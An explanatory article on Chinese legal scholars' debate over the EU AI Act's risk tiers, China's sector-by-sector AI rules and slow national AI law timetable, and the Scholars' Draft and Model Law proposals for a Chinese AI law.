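# Chinese legal scholars on the EU AI Act and its lessons for a Chinese AI law

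## The EU AI Act and China's plans for a national AI law

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). It came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers all sectors and places heavier duties on companies for riskier systems. China has no such law. Its regulators have issued separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, chatbots and other technologies. In 2023 the government announced that it would prepare a general AI law, but it has not yet published a draft. Chinese law professors have written their own drafts, and they disagree about how much of the EU's design a Chinese law should adopt.

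### How the EU Act works

Chinese lawyers can study the Act at first hand, because Ding Xiaodong, in *欧盟《人工智能法》译文全文* ("Full translation of the EU AI Act"), put all of it into Chinese. Ding teaches law at Renmin University in Beijing. As the EU adopted it in 2024, the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and it sorts AI systems mostly by the purpose they serve. Lawyers usually describe the result as four tiers:

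- Prohibited practices. Social scoring is an example: nobody may rate people over time on their behaviour or character if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to what they did.
- High-risk systems, which may go on sale only after the provider has met a long set of requirements. Software that ranks job applicants belongs here.
- Limited-risk systems, which carry duties of openness. People who write to a customer-service chatbot must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine.
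- Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, for which the Act adds practically nothing.

Most of the law's requirements apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to assess before sale, as with many medical devices. It can also be high-risk because it serves a purpose listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring or border control. A provider can exempt a listed system by showing that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but must record that assessment and register the system. Listed systems that profile people cannot be exempted. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add or remove listed uses without a new law, using criteria set in the Act. Several Chinese scholars object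 to sorting AI into risk tiers at all.

Before its first sale, the company behind the hiring software must set up a risk management process. It must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them by design where it can, test the system against measures chosen in advance, and repeat all this for as long as the system is in use. Its training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and the company must check them for bias. It must also write technical documentation detailed enough for an authority to check the system, and keep it for ten years. The software must log its own operation and allow for human oversight. Under the Act, the person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting its output out of habit, overrule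 it and stop it.

A conformity assessment then establishes whether the system meets these requirements. For most uses on the list, the provider does this assessment itself. Outside bodies assess AI in regulated products and some biometric systems. The provider signs a declaration, affixes the CE mark (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules) and registers the system in an EU database. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system, report serious incidents and, if something is wrong, correct or recall it.

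General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have no single purpose, so they fit badly into a scheme that depends on purpose. The Act therefore has a separate chapter for them. Their providers must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes systemic risk where training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations.

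Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, including those by providers of general-purpose models, the ceiling is €15 million or 3%. A Chinese company must comply with the Act if it sells an AI system in the EU, or if its system runs in China but people use the output in the EU. Military AI, scientific research and most development work before a product reaches the market fall outside the Act. The duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, because an amending package, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them.

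### What China has instead

Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, describes the Chinese method as one of "small incisions", in which regulators wait for a technology or use to cause concern and then write a rule for it. These rules build on three general statutes, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. In 2025 lawmakers added an article on AI, Article 20, to the Cybersecurity Law. It directs the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen ethics, risk prevention and safety supervision. The article sets no detailed duties for companies, but it gives regulators a statutory basis for further AI rules.

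The binding detail is in measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has issued, often together with other ministries.

| Subject of the rules | In force since | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 2022 | Be transparent about the algorithm; let users switch off personalised recommendations |
| Deep synthesis (deepfakes, cloned voices) | 2023 | Verify users' real names; mark synthetic content |
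| Generative AI services open to the public | 15 August 2023 | Use lawful training data; prevent unlawful or discriminatory output; handle complaints |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | 1 September 2025 | Attach a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata |
| Ethics review | March 2026 | Set up an internal ethics committee; send certain high-risk projects to outside experts |
| Human-like chatbots and AI companions | July 2026 | Disclose that the service is AI; guard against emotional dependence; protect minors |

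China's generative AI rules came less than a year after ChatGPT's release. *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), from DigiChina, a forum at Stanford University, recounts that regulators drafted the rules, revised them significantly and put them into force when the plan for a general AI law had only just become public. The rules do not cover research and development that the public cannot access.

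Much of this regulation relies on filing (备案), the registration of a service or model with a regulator. The algorithm rules introduced this duty for services with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation", meaning roughly that they could sway or organise large numbers of people. Providers of these services must file with the CAC and undergo a security assessment. The generative AI rules use the same test, and providers whose services meet it must complete the filing and any required assessment before launch.

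The researcher Tom Abram, interviewed in ISDP's *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026), says that the 2023 rules introduced licensing for AI models, although the word "filing" suggests a notification. For a company that cannot open its service until the filing is complete, filing may differ little from licensing. In April 2026, according to Legal 500, the CAC began a nationwide campaign against unlawful AI applications, including those with missing filings, and in June it opened a platform for public complaints.

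China's trigger for filing differs from the EU's test for high risk. An applicant-ranking tool used inside one company is high-risk in Europe, yet it would hardly count as able to mobilise society. A popular chatbot has to go through filing in China, while in Europe the chatbot itself may be subject to little more than a requirement to tell users that it is a machine. Abram's explanation to ISDP was that the Chinese authorities care first about social stability and the Communist Party's control over information, and less about individual rights as such. That fits the filing rules well, but the other Chinese rules less well. Users' right to refuse personalised recommendations and the protection of minors from AI companions look much like consumer protection anywhere, and the 2026 ethics rules single out certain activities as high-risk.

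Courts deal with much of what the special rules leave open. The Beijing Internet Court found that an AI companion app had infringed a person's rights by using their name and likeness without permission. In a dispute over images of the character Ultraman, a Hangzhou court held that an AI platform can share liability for copyright infringement if it profits from the infringement and fails to take reasonable care. Both courts applied the general law on personality rights and copyright, without needing an AI statute.

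China often regulates a field piece by piece and consolidates the rules later. Abram cites commercial space activity as another example. Several authorities now issue AI rules, and there is no single AI regulator. Some Chinese experts consider the rules fragmented and want a comprehensive national law to organize them.

### The official timetable, 2023 to 2026

The State Council, China's cabinet, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC) each publish a yearly plan for new legislation. The Standing Committee passes most laws between the full congress's annual sessions. The plans rank named bills due for submission or review that year first, followed by projects in preparation. Sometimes a subject appears only as an aim in the introductory text, with no bill attached. The AI law has moved down this ranking in the State Council's plans since 2023, even as officials have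 promised to speed it up.

Caixin Global's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) reported that the State Council's plan in June 2023 included preparing a draft AI law for the Standing Committee's review. Coco Feng (2023), writing in the *South China Morning Post*, took this to mean that a draft would be ready within the year, and presented it as part of a Chinese effort to lead the world in regulating AI. No draft appeared that year, and the State Council listed the bill again in 2024. The law firm Akin Gump noted in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) that the text was not public.

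The AI bill no longer appeared in the State Council's legislative plan for 2025. The plan's annex, *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2025) ("Legislative projects and drafting units"), lists 16 bills for submission and another 25 in preparation, none of them an AI law. *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025), a Trivium China newsletter for businesses, commented that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder". The Standing Committee, however, kept AI legislation in its own plan for 2025. NPC delegates have repeatedly proposed an AI law, but Changhao Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, from early 2026, found no meaningful news of it in the reports of the committees that handle such proposals.

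In March 2026, the Standing Committee's chairman, Zhao Leji, listed the laws that the committee would "formulate" or "revise" that year, from a law on state-owned assets to the Water Law, in *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (2026). On AI, he promised to "strengthen legislative research". The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026) ("Legislative work plan for 2026"), one of two plans that followed on 11 May, names 34 bills for review. It lists legislation on "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" separately, among preparatory projects that the responsible bodies are to research and draft without delay and that the committee will review "as circumstances warrant" (视情安排审议).

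The State Council's plan of the same day sounds firmer. In its preface, the cabinet says it will accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence" (translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan*, 2026). But the plan lists 14 bills for submission and 28 more in preparation, including a law against cybercrime and changes to the blood donation law, and again none is an AI law. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, says in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) ("Give prominence to encouraging innovation and supporting development") that the two plans mean China is moving forward with high-quality AI legislation. He may be right, but neither plan gives a date for an AI law.

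Since then the push has come from the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. Its spokesperson promised on 31 July to speed up the AI law, according to ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) ("Planning agency to speed up the AI Law"). On 3 November another official at the agency, Wang Ruomeng, promised faster work on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation and on laws for data, computing power, algorithms and the most important uses of AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) ("China to speed up foundational and comprehensive AI legislation"). The agency wants a general law and narrower rules at the same time, and has not said which should come first.

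Narrower rules are moving faster than a national AI law. Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that the Standing Committee's August session considered a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles. Cities and provinces are also legislating, and *AI立法地方探路* (2026) ("Local governments scout the way for AI legislation"), in the state news magazine Liaowang, presents their work as a trial run for national rules. At its next session, which closed on 6 November, the Standing Committee ratified an agreement to set up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The laws it adopted, listed in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), did not include an AI law.

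By early December 2026 the government had still not published a draft, though one may well exist inside the ministries. Chinese departments write bills internally, and the public often sees a text only when the Standing Committee asks for comments after a first reading.

### Who takes part

The public debate over the future law is mostly among academics from university law faculties and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body. Research institutes attached to ministries, such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, also publish on AI regulation. The best-known drafts are the Model Law, led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and the Scholars' Draft, written by professors at several institutions. Zhejiang University added another in October 2026. None of these has official force, but such drafts are an accepted part of Chinese law-making.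 Scholars usually propose two or three versions before an important law passes, according to the state-run Global Times, which adds that the group behind the Scholars' Draft drew on seven universities and institutes, all with experience of legislative work. In its 2026 plan, the NPC Standing Committee calls for closer contact with think tanks, research institutes and the China Law Society, the official association of the legal profession, and for using their research. The State Council, in its own 2026 plan as translated by China IP Law Update, names the China Law Society as joint drafter, with the Ministry of Justice, of regulations on supply chain security. Ministries are free to ignore the scholars' drafts, but as long as the government keeps its own text private, they are the only full versions of a Chinese AI law that outsiders can read and criticise.

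## Whether China should adopt the EU's risk tiers

Ding Xiaodong, the Renmin University professor who translated the EU AI Act into Chinese, has argued against copying it. In *人工智能风险的法律规制* ("The legal regulation of AI risk"), published in the journal Science of Law (法律科学) in 2024, Ding grants that the Act's risk classification is partly reasonable but thinks the EU was wrong to try to fit every AI risk into one scheme. Ding wants China to regulate AI setting by setting.

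### Ding's objections to the tiers

Ding separates product risk from risk to fundamental rights, and sees a tension in a law that covers both. A surgical robot that cuts in the wrong place is a product risk. Engineers can measure how often this happens, and a robot that is safe in one member state is safe in the others. Software that ranks job applicants can work as its makers intended and still violate someone's rights. That depends on who applied, what the job requires and what discrimination law allows. Yet the Act requires the providers of both systems to go through much the same steps, from risk management to the CE mark.

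Ding also calls the grading unscientific and rigid. The Act assigns tiers to categories of use, although the danger can vary widely within a category. Credit scoring of individuals, for example, is high-risk whether the customer wants a mortgage or a small instalment loan for a phone. The Act has no formula for turning the probability and severity of harm into a tier, and legislators settled the list of high-risk uses by negotiation.

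Ding finds the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models unreasonable too, and traces all these faults to the pursuit of uniform regulation.

### Scenario-based regulation

Ding instead proposes scenario-based regulation (场景化规制). The state would supervise AI in the settings where people use it, through the industry rules and legal relationships that already apply there. It would mainly regulate the organisations that use AI and the finished products that contain it.

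Suppose a travel company uses a general-purpose model to translate hotel reviews, and a bank uses the same model to score loan applicants. Ding's approach leaves a bad translation to the travel company and its customers, under ordinary contract and consumer law. The bank has to follow lending rules, and a borrower it has wronged can sue. The model's developer regulates itself, except where national security or major public safety is at stake. If a welfare office used the model to decide who receives benefits, claimants could not go elsewhere, as a borrower can. Different rules would apply to the office, because Ding wants the law to treat public authorities separately from companies.

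In these cases, the EU Act differs less from Ding's approach than Ding's criticism suggests. The translation tool would carry few duties or none. The credit-scoring system would be high-risk, and a bank that used a general-purpose system for this would take on the provider's duties. So the bank carries much of the burden under either approach. But the EU also imposes duties on the model's developer, and the bank must meet the Act's requirements before using the system. Ding would rely mainly on tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, to discipline companies after harm occurs.

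Tort law is the weakest part of the plan. A rejected borrower may never learn that software decided the outcome, and may lose too little to justify a lawsuit. Ding took up this difficulty a few months later in *从网络、个人信息到人工智能* (2025) ("From the internet and personal information to AI"). Traditional tort law focuses on deliberate harm to a few people, but digital technology can slightly harm millions or create a risk that has not yet injured anyone. Ding therefore wants tort law to deter harm and protect groups as well as compensate individuals, and to base liability on who should bear responsibility rather than on personal fault and a clear chain of causes. Until China carries out this large reform, lawsuits would be a poor substitute for checking systems before they are used.

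The exception for national security and major public safety could also be very wide. China's regulators already require filing for chatbots that might sway public opinion. If they regard such influence as a matter of public safety, they would keep much of their current control over AI providers under Ding's scheme.

### How rigid the Act is

The criticism that the Act is rigid is only partly fair to its text. The Act sorts systems by their intended purpose, which already takes the scenario into account.

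Delilegal's *欧盟《人工智能法案》(中、英对照)第1-33条* (2024) gives Chinese readers a bilingual text of the Act's first 33 articles, including Article 6(3). That provision exempts software for narrow procedural tasks from the high-risk tier. It also exempts systems that only improve finished human work, flag departures from earlier decisions without replacing human review, or prepare material for an assessment. The Act's preamble lists translating initial documents as an example of preparatory work, so a bank could have a model translate a foreign applicant's papers without running a high-risk system. The exemption would not normally cover a model that scores the applicant, because such scoring normally involves profiling.

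Under Article 7, the European Commission can add a use to the list only within the eight areas already covered, such as employment or education, and only if the risk is at least as great as that of the uses already there. Adding a new area requires new legislation. The Commission can delete a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. It has to consider, among other things, how far people depend on the result, whether they can undo the harm, what good the system does and what remedies other laws provide. The list can therefore change, though slowly. But Ding's objection holds on one point, because the Act does not allow a regulator to move one lender's scoring tool into a lower tier on the grounds that its loans are small and its borrowers risk little.

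Two examples that other Chinese scholars use against the Act are less convincing. Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法* ("AI legislation"), draw on Ding to argue that a strict reading of the ban on subliminal influence could outlaw personalised recommendations, such as those on the video app Douyin and the shopping site Taobao. But the ban applies only where a technique materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. According to the preamble, ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. Xu and Zhang also warn that a high-risk label could hold back self-driving cars long after they have become safe. For cars, however, the Act leaves the detail to EU vehicle law, and most of its own high-risk requirements do not apply to them directly, which is close to the treatment by sector that Xu and Zhang recommend.

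They also complain that the criteria are so elastic that a new interpretation could change a system's tier, a fault that is almost the opposite of rigidity. Wolfgang Däubler (2024), a law professor at the University of Bremen, stresses the same fault in *《欧盟人工智能法案》的背景、主要内容与评价* ("The EU AI Act: background, main content and assessment"), written for a Chinese journal. He expects vague provisions to make the Act hard to apply and fears that it will overburden small companies. The tiers do make some difference for workers, though. Däubler explains that an employer's use of AI to analyse employees' emotions may be banned outright, while the duties attached to other workplace systems depend on whether they are high-risk.

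Ebers (2024), another European critic, comes closer to Ding's criticism of the Act. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* argues that the Act departs from the risk-based approach it claims to follow because it fixes categories in advance, makes limited use of evidence and does not properly weigh risks against benefits. These flaws lead Ding to give up a single risk scale, but Ebers wants the EU to correct them when it implements the Act and to apply such a scale more carefully.

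### Judging AI by what it can do

Sun Xiaoxia, who heads an institute for digital law at Zhejiang University, objects to basing a law on risk lists at all. In *中國人工智能立法* (2026) ("AI legislation in China"), which the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century published in June, Sun divides the Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, into 能, what a system can do, and 智, its judgement, which covers understanding, explaining and correcting its own mistakes. Sun argues that many current systems have far more ability than judgement, and that how dangerous this is depends on the task. A powerful model that cannot explain itself may do little harm in a video game but a great deal in a hospital, where a more limited system with clear boundaries may be acceptable.

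Sun wants the law to match ability, judgement and task, and to change its tools as the technology develops. Since nobody can observe judgement directly, regulators would look for outward signs of it, such as whether a medical system gives reasons for its findings and still works on patients from another hospital. The balance would differ by field:

- In courts and schools, human judgement comes before efficiency.
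- In medicine, driving and military use, ability and judgement must both meet safety standards.
- In finance and public administration, audits and protection against discrimination come first.
- In media and industry, efficiency may come first, as long as companies respect copyright, truthfulness and labour protection.

Sun faults the EU for sorting AI by field and by its consequences for rights, while leaving capability out of the main classification. Sun thinks this leads to too much regulation of immature systems and possibly too little of highly autonomous ones that work across several fields. The concern about autonomous systems is serious, because an AI agent that can write code, make purchases and answer letters has no single intended purpose. The complaint about immature systems is harder to reconcile with the rest of the article, where Sun treats systems with strong ability and weak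 judgement as the dangerous ones. The EU does take some account of capability, since its extra duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk depend on it, with computing power as a rough proxy. Sun's own scheme also sorts fields into four groups by what could go wrong in them, and Sun does not propose a minimum standard for judgement.

Lin Huanmin (2024), in *论人工智能立法的基本路径* ("The basic path of AI legislation"), also objects that managing risk means letting some harm happen. Lin agrees that regulators will struggle to assess and classify risks, but wants the law to rely more on rights. The law should leave research largely to scientists, with ethics built into their work. It should create new rights for the use of AI, in terms broad enough for courts to weigh them differently in different settings. Such rights would protect people harmed by systems that regulators had placed in a low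 tier, but would also leave companies less certain in advance of what they must do.

### Proposals to adapt the tiers

Other scholars would keep some form of risk grading. In *人工智能监管的路径选择* ("Choosing a path for AI regulation"), Wang Tianfan (2024) of Beihang University in Beijing recommends combining horizontal rules, which apply to AI everywhere, with vertical rules for particular fields or technologies. Wang notes that the EU's mainly horizontal law faces trouble over technical standards, raises companies' costs and is expensive to enforce. Instead of the British or American approach, Wang prefers a mixture that follows China's own AI strategy.

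Xu and Zhang propose a general law for the rules that all uses of AI share, with special rules for fields such as medicine, finance and transport. Regulators would set the risk level in each setting based on how many people the system reaches, how mature the technology is, how likely accidents are, how far the damage could spread and whose interests it would hurt, and could lower the level later. Recommendations on Douyin or Taobao would stay legal under this scheme. Designs that sign consumers up or renew their subscriptions without consent would be prohibited.

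Xu and Zhang have a good reason for departing from the EU. The EU chose a single law partly to stop member states from splitting the European market with 27 sets of rules, and negotiating a separate law for every sector would have taken too much effort. China has one national legislature, so it does not face that problem. However, Xu and Zhang take the idea of general and special rules from another scholar, Shen Weixing, and as they describe it, local legislatures write the rules for each scenario. If Shenzhen and Shanghai graded self-driving systems differently, China would have the same fragmentation that the EU was trying to avoid.

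Flexible grading is also a problem for companies, which have to know their duties before they build a product. Xu and Zhang point out that China's rules on algorithms and generative AI already call for classification and grading, but mostly in passing. They say the exercise easily becomes a formality without clear standards.

Wang Chunxiao and Li Huaisheng (2024), in *面向风险的人工智能监管进展、创新与启示* ("Risk-oriented AI regulation"), are more favourable to the European model. They credit the EU with a new approach to supervision that can respond as risks change, and want China to build its own risk-oriented laws suited to domestic conditions. They propose that courts, market regulators and companies work together, with public education about AI as a further safeguard. Huang Hai and Wang Shuai (2024), in *人工智能去风险原则下的分级治理* ("Tiered governance of AI"), stay even closer to the EU's tiers, proposing to grade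 AI systems and attach proportionate duties and liability to each grade.

Some scholars would combine risk tiers with scenario-based rules. Wang Yi (2026), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes a dedicated AI law that uses both in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* ("Trustworthiness as the aim of AI legislation"). Wang reports criticism that strict European grading makes it harder for small firms to innovate, and that permissive American rules invite data abuse and discrimination. The proposed law would aim at public trust, which Wang thinks can reconcile safety, efficiency and innovation. The aim is attractive, but regulators would still have to decide which systems need checking before people can trust them.

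A draft Chinese standard from 2026 would grade AI applications by security level. China Briefing, a business information service, thinks the standard could become the basis for heavier filing, assessment or licensing duties at the higher levels, and considers it similar to the EU's risk-based approach. China may therefore end up with something like risk tiers through technical standards even if a future AI law does not include them.

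### Borrowing the regulatory sandbox

Critics and admirers of the tiers both support the EU's use of regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision before putting it on the market. Britain's financial regulator started the first one in 2015. Zhang Guangwei (2024), in *欧盟人工智能监管沙盒制度的功能、局限及其启示* ("The EU's AI regulatory sandbox"), reports that more than 800 firms had taken part by October 2023 and had reached the market about 40% faster on average. The regulator selects the firms it admits, so stronger companies may account for some of that gain. China has run financial sandboxes since 2019 and introduced one for car safety in 2022.

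In the EU's version, companies get advice on how to comply, small firms get priority, and regulators learn how the rules work on real products. Zhang finds three gaps, working from the text that negotiators agreed in December 2023:

- Liability. A company that follows the sandbox plan and the regulator's guidance escapes fines, but it must still compensate outsiders whom its tests harm.
- Incentives. If a sandbox offers too little, companies will stay away. If it is too generous, some will use it to get around the ordinary rules.
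- Data. Developers may reuse personal data for certain public-interest projects, which fits awkwardly with the EU's data protection law, and they could face penalties under both laws.

The Act as adopted also rules out fines under other laws, including data protection law, if the authority responsible for those laws helped supervise the test and the company followed its guidance in good faith. Liability is a harder problem. Shielding companies from claims would encourage them to experiment, but an injured bystander would bear the loss unless insurance or a public fund paid. Such protection would also weaken the tort law that Ding relies on.

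For China, Zhang recommends separate sandbox goals for each industry, clear duties for regulators and participants, temporary exemptions from penalties, and stronger data protection, including anonymisation. Zhang also recommends that every test have a definite end, when the regulator approves the product, requires changes or refuses it, and both sides write up what they learned. Such a sandbox does not depend on EU-style tiers. Lin, who rejects risk management as the basis of an AI law, also supports sandboxes, and Huang and Wang Shuai want them for small firms.

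### Whether the EU's rules will spread anyway

China might have less of a choice if EU rules became the world standard. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls it the "Brussels effect" when companies adopt European rules everywhere because they cannot do without European customers. Su Kezhen and Shen Wei (2024), in *欧盟人工智能治理方案会产生“布鲁塞尔效应”吗？* ("Will the EU's approach to AI governance produce a 'Brussels effect'?"), set out her five conditions for this effect. The regulator needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and a preference for strict ones. It must regulate something that cannot move elsewhere, such as sales to consumers. And companies must find it impossible or too expensive to keep a separate version of the product for other countries.

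Su and Shen, both at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, think the EU has the market size and regulatory capacity to spread its rules abroad. They point to the nearly $10 billion it fined Google between 2017 and 2019. But they expect the AI Act's spread to be slow and difficult, because the leading AI companies are based elsewhere and their governments have their own rules. In 2022, private investment in AI was $47.4 billion in the United States and $13.4 billion in China. Companies can also often switch off an AI feature for European users and leave it on for everyone else, which may be a further obstacle.

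Later work also suggests that other countries are unlikely to adopt the Act in full. *欧盟《人工智能法》的实施压力与规则外溢* (2026) ("Implementation pressures and the regulatory spillover of the EU AI Act") cites the law's complexity, its overlap with other EU laws and the limited influence of Europe's AI industry. The article advises China to borrow individual tools, such as sandboxes and phased implementation, rather than copy the Act's overall model. Coringrato (2025), in *Global Approaches to Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, finds that the EU's risk-based thinking is spreading unevenly through international frameworks, while parts of its tier system remain largely unique to Europe.

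Xu and Zhang see the Act's application outside the EU as protectionism by a region that imports most of its AI. Yet they want a Chinese AI law to cover activities abroad that affect China's interests, along with a mechanism to block other countries' laws from applying to activities in China in the same way.

Shen has since put more weight on China's existing way of regulating. In their 2024 article, Shen and Su describe China's rules for particular uses as flexible but lacking an overall design, and recommend combining general and special laws. In *人工智能国际法与国内法的双向互动* (2025) ("The two-way interaction of international and domestic AI law"), Shen and Chen Xu'anli treat the speed of scenario-based rules as an advantage that could help Chinese law influence other countries. Xu and Zhang note, however, that China's main rules on algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI currently apply only within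 its borders.

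## Scholars' drafts of a law meant to promote development

Ding Xiaodong would leave most AI to the rules that already govern each industry. Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, argues in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》？* ("What kind of AI law does China need?", 2024) that China needs a general AI law in addition to those rules, with development as its first aim. Zhang would model the law on the general part of a legal code, which states broad rules and leaves the detail for later. Zhang wants it to suit China's stage of development and borrow from foreign law only where that helps.

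Scholars who wrote the two leading drafts defended their work in Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024) ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility"), a symposium that the journal of Beihang University published that May. Six of the eight contributors, including Zhang, had written the Scholars' Draft, and a seventh, Zhou Hui, leads the team behind the Model Law. None of the contributors opposes an AI law, but they differ a good deal over what it should do.

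### Why development comes first

Zhang calls China a "leading catcher-up" (领先的追赶者), a country near the front of the field but still behind the United States. For such a country, Zhang writes, "failure to develop is the greatest insecurity" (不发展是最大的不安全). The phrase comes from Premier Li Qiang. Zhang cites a People's Daily report of 20 June 2023 on Li's meeting with German business representatives.

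The slogan is useful in Chinese debates about legislation because it makes development part of security. Lawmakers are officially supposed to balance the two, and the slogan lets someone who wants to relax a rule claim to be protecting the country. But it gives little help in judging any particular rule, since a developer can fall behind because of paperwork or because a serious accident has put customers off.

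Zhao Jingwu, another author of the Scholars' Draft, and Zhou Ruijue, a postdoctoral researcher in computer science, push the argument further in the Beihang symposium. They complain that risk prevention has become the default frame for research on AI law, and that scholars often overlook what should be the law's first aim, innovation. In their view the market should lead and the state should step in where it fails. They expect three such failures:

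- A company without serious rivals may see no reason to improve its product.
- A company with a huge user base may release inferior versions of its product to tie up resources that competitors need.
- Early entrants may keep later ones away from resources that everyone should be able to use.

For these reasons Zhao and Zhou Ruijue want the law to secure the supply of algorithms, computing power and data. They also assume that the risks of AI had settled into familiar types by 2024, even after the release of stronger systems such as Sora and Claude. That assumption now looks mistaken, since Legal 500 lists rules on AI agents and on emotionally engaging AI companions among China's regulatory work in 2026.

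### The Scholars' Draft

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, devote 18 of their draft's 96 articles to promoting AI development. The state would build public computing platforms and ensure that small and medium-sized companies can use them. It would also support work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Regulators would have industry bodies draw up a catalogue of recommended algorithms, and provincial governments would pool public data for AI developers. Companies running key projects would receive tax credits, and public buyers would give priority to safe and reliable AI.

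Under most of these articles, the state "supports" or "encourages" something, without a budget or a deadline. The article on training data is firmer and would let a developer train a model on copyrighted material without permission or payment if the use differs from the material's original purpose, does not affect its normal use and does not unreasonably harm the owner. The developer would have to mark the source conspicuously, which seems manageable for a few archives but much less so for billions of web pages.

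Cheng Ying, a co-author at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, gives the practical reason in the symposium. Research among Chinese developers found that they train large models mostly on foreign open-source datasets. Chinese datasets come largely from local government portals and major news sites, partly because copyright prevents developers from using commercial data and academic databases.

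The draft concentrates its extra duties on "critical AI" (关键人工智能), which has three main categories:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure;
- AI with a significant impact on personal rights such as life, freedom and dignity;
- foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and scale of use.

Other laws and regulations could add to the list. Developers and providers of critical AI would need a dedicated safety body, a named person in charge, an emergency plan and at least one risk assessment a year. They would also have to disclose risks to users. If such a system caused damage, its provider would have to pay compensation unless it could prove it was not at fault. Victims can seldom see how a system works, so this rule would make lawsuits easier for them, which addresses part of the problem with Ding's reliance on tort law.

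Under the Scholars' Draft, the regulator identifies critical AI and notifies the provider, which then has seven working days to register. That would spare small companies some of the legal advice they need in the EU, where they classify their own products. But a harmful system could run for months before an official noticed it. The draft also does not set the thresholds for foundation models.

The draft excludes scientific research and free, open-source AI. The open-source exemption is much wider than the EU's. Under the EU Act, an open-source system is still covered if it is high-risk, and developers of open models with systemic risk keep their duties. Under the Chinese draft, even a foundation model powerful enough to count as critical would be exempt if its developer released it as free, open-source software. Han Xuzhi, another co-author, defends the exemption by arguing that developers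 can hardly control what others do with an open model. That is true, but developers also cannot recall an open model, which is a reason to check the most powerful ones before release.

A company that sells a product built on an open model would still have to comply. The draft generally places liability on whoever builds on or uses a foundation model. The model's provider shares liability if it knew or should have known about illegal use and did nothing, unless the model is open-source.

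Compliant firms also get some relief from penalties. Serious breaches could bring fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. A company that has run an effective compliance system, cooperates with the investigation, corrects the fault and accepts its punishment could have the penalty reduced or cancelled. Developers and providers that admit guilt could get similar relief from criminal penalties. This relief would not cover compensation, so a person harmed by an AI system could still sue.

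Finally, regulators would grade AI and revise the grades as technology, industries and uses change. Zhang argues in the symposium that this avoids treating every system alike. The grades would reflect possible harm and how important a type of AI is to economic and social development. The draft does not specify whether greater importance calls for stricter or more lenient supervision.

The Scholars' Draft has a smaller top tier than the EU Act but stricter minimum requirements. Every developer and provider within its scope must assess safety risks, including possible bias, before launch and keep the report for at least three years. The maker of a paid spam filter would have to do this, although the EU Act imposes practically no duties on it. Cheng told Global Times that the proposal regulates only critical AI and keeps that class small, in contrast to the EU's four tiers and eight high-risk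 areas. This is not quite accurate, because the assessment duty also covers AI outside that class.

AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024) under its original date, 16 March 2024. The Model Law has changed more often than this draft.

### The Model Law

Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, explains version 2.0 of the Model Law in the symposium. The draft law is built around a negative list, and anyone who wants to develop or provide AI on the list must first get a permit. A service that is not on the list has to file with the regulator once it reaches a certain number of users, and the regulator supervises it afterwards. Smaller services don't have to file, and neither do companies that only research and develop AI that is not on the list.

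Zhou says the drafting team preferred the list to risk grading because AI changes quickly and still has much room to grow. Unclear grading standards would make it hard for companies to plan and would raise their compliance costs. A list makes planning easier once it exists, but deciding what goes on it raises many of the same questions about harm and probability. Commenting on version 1.0 for DigiChina, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy, found the text unclear on how regulators would draw up the list and saw some resemblance to the EU's risk-based approach.

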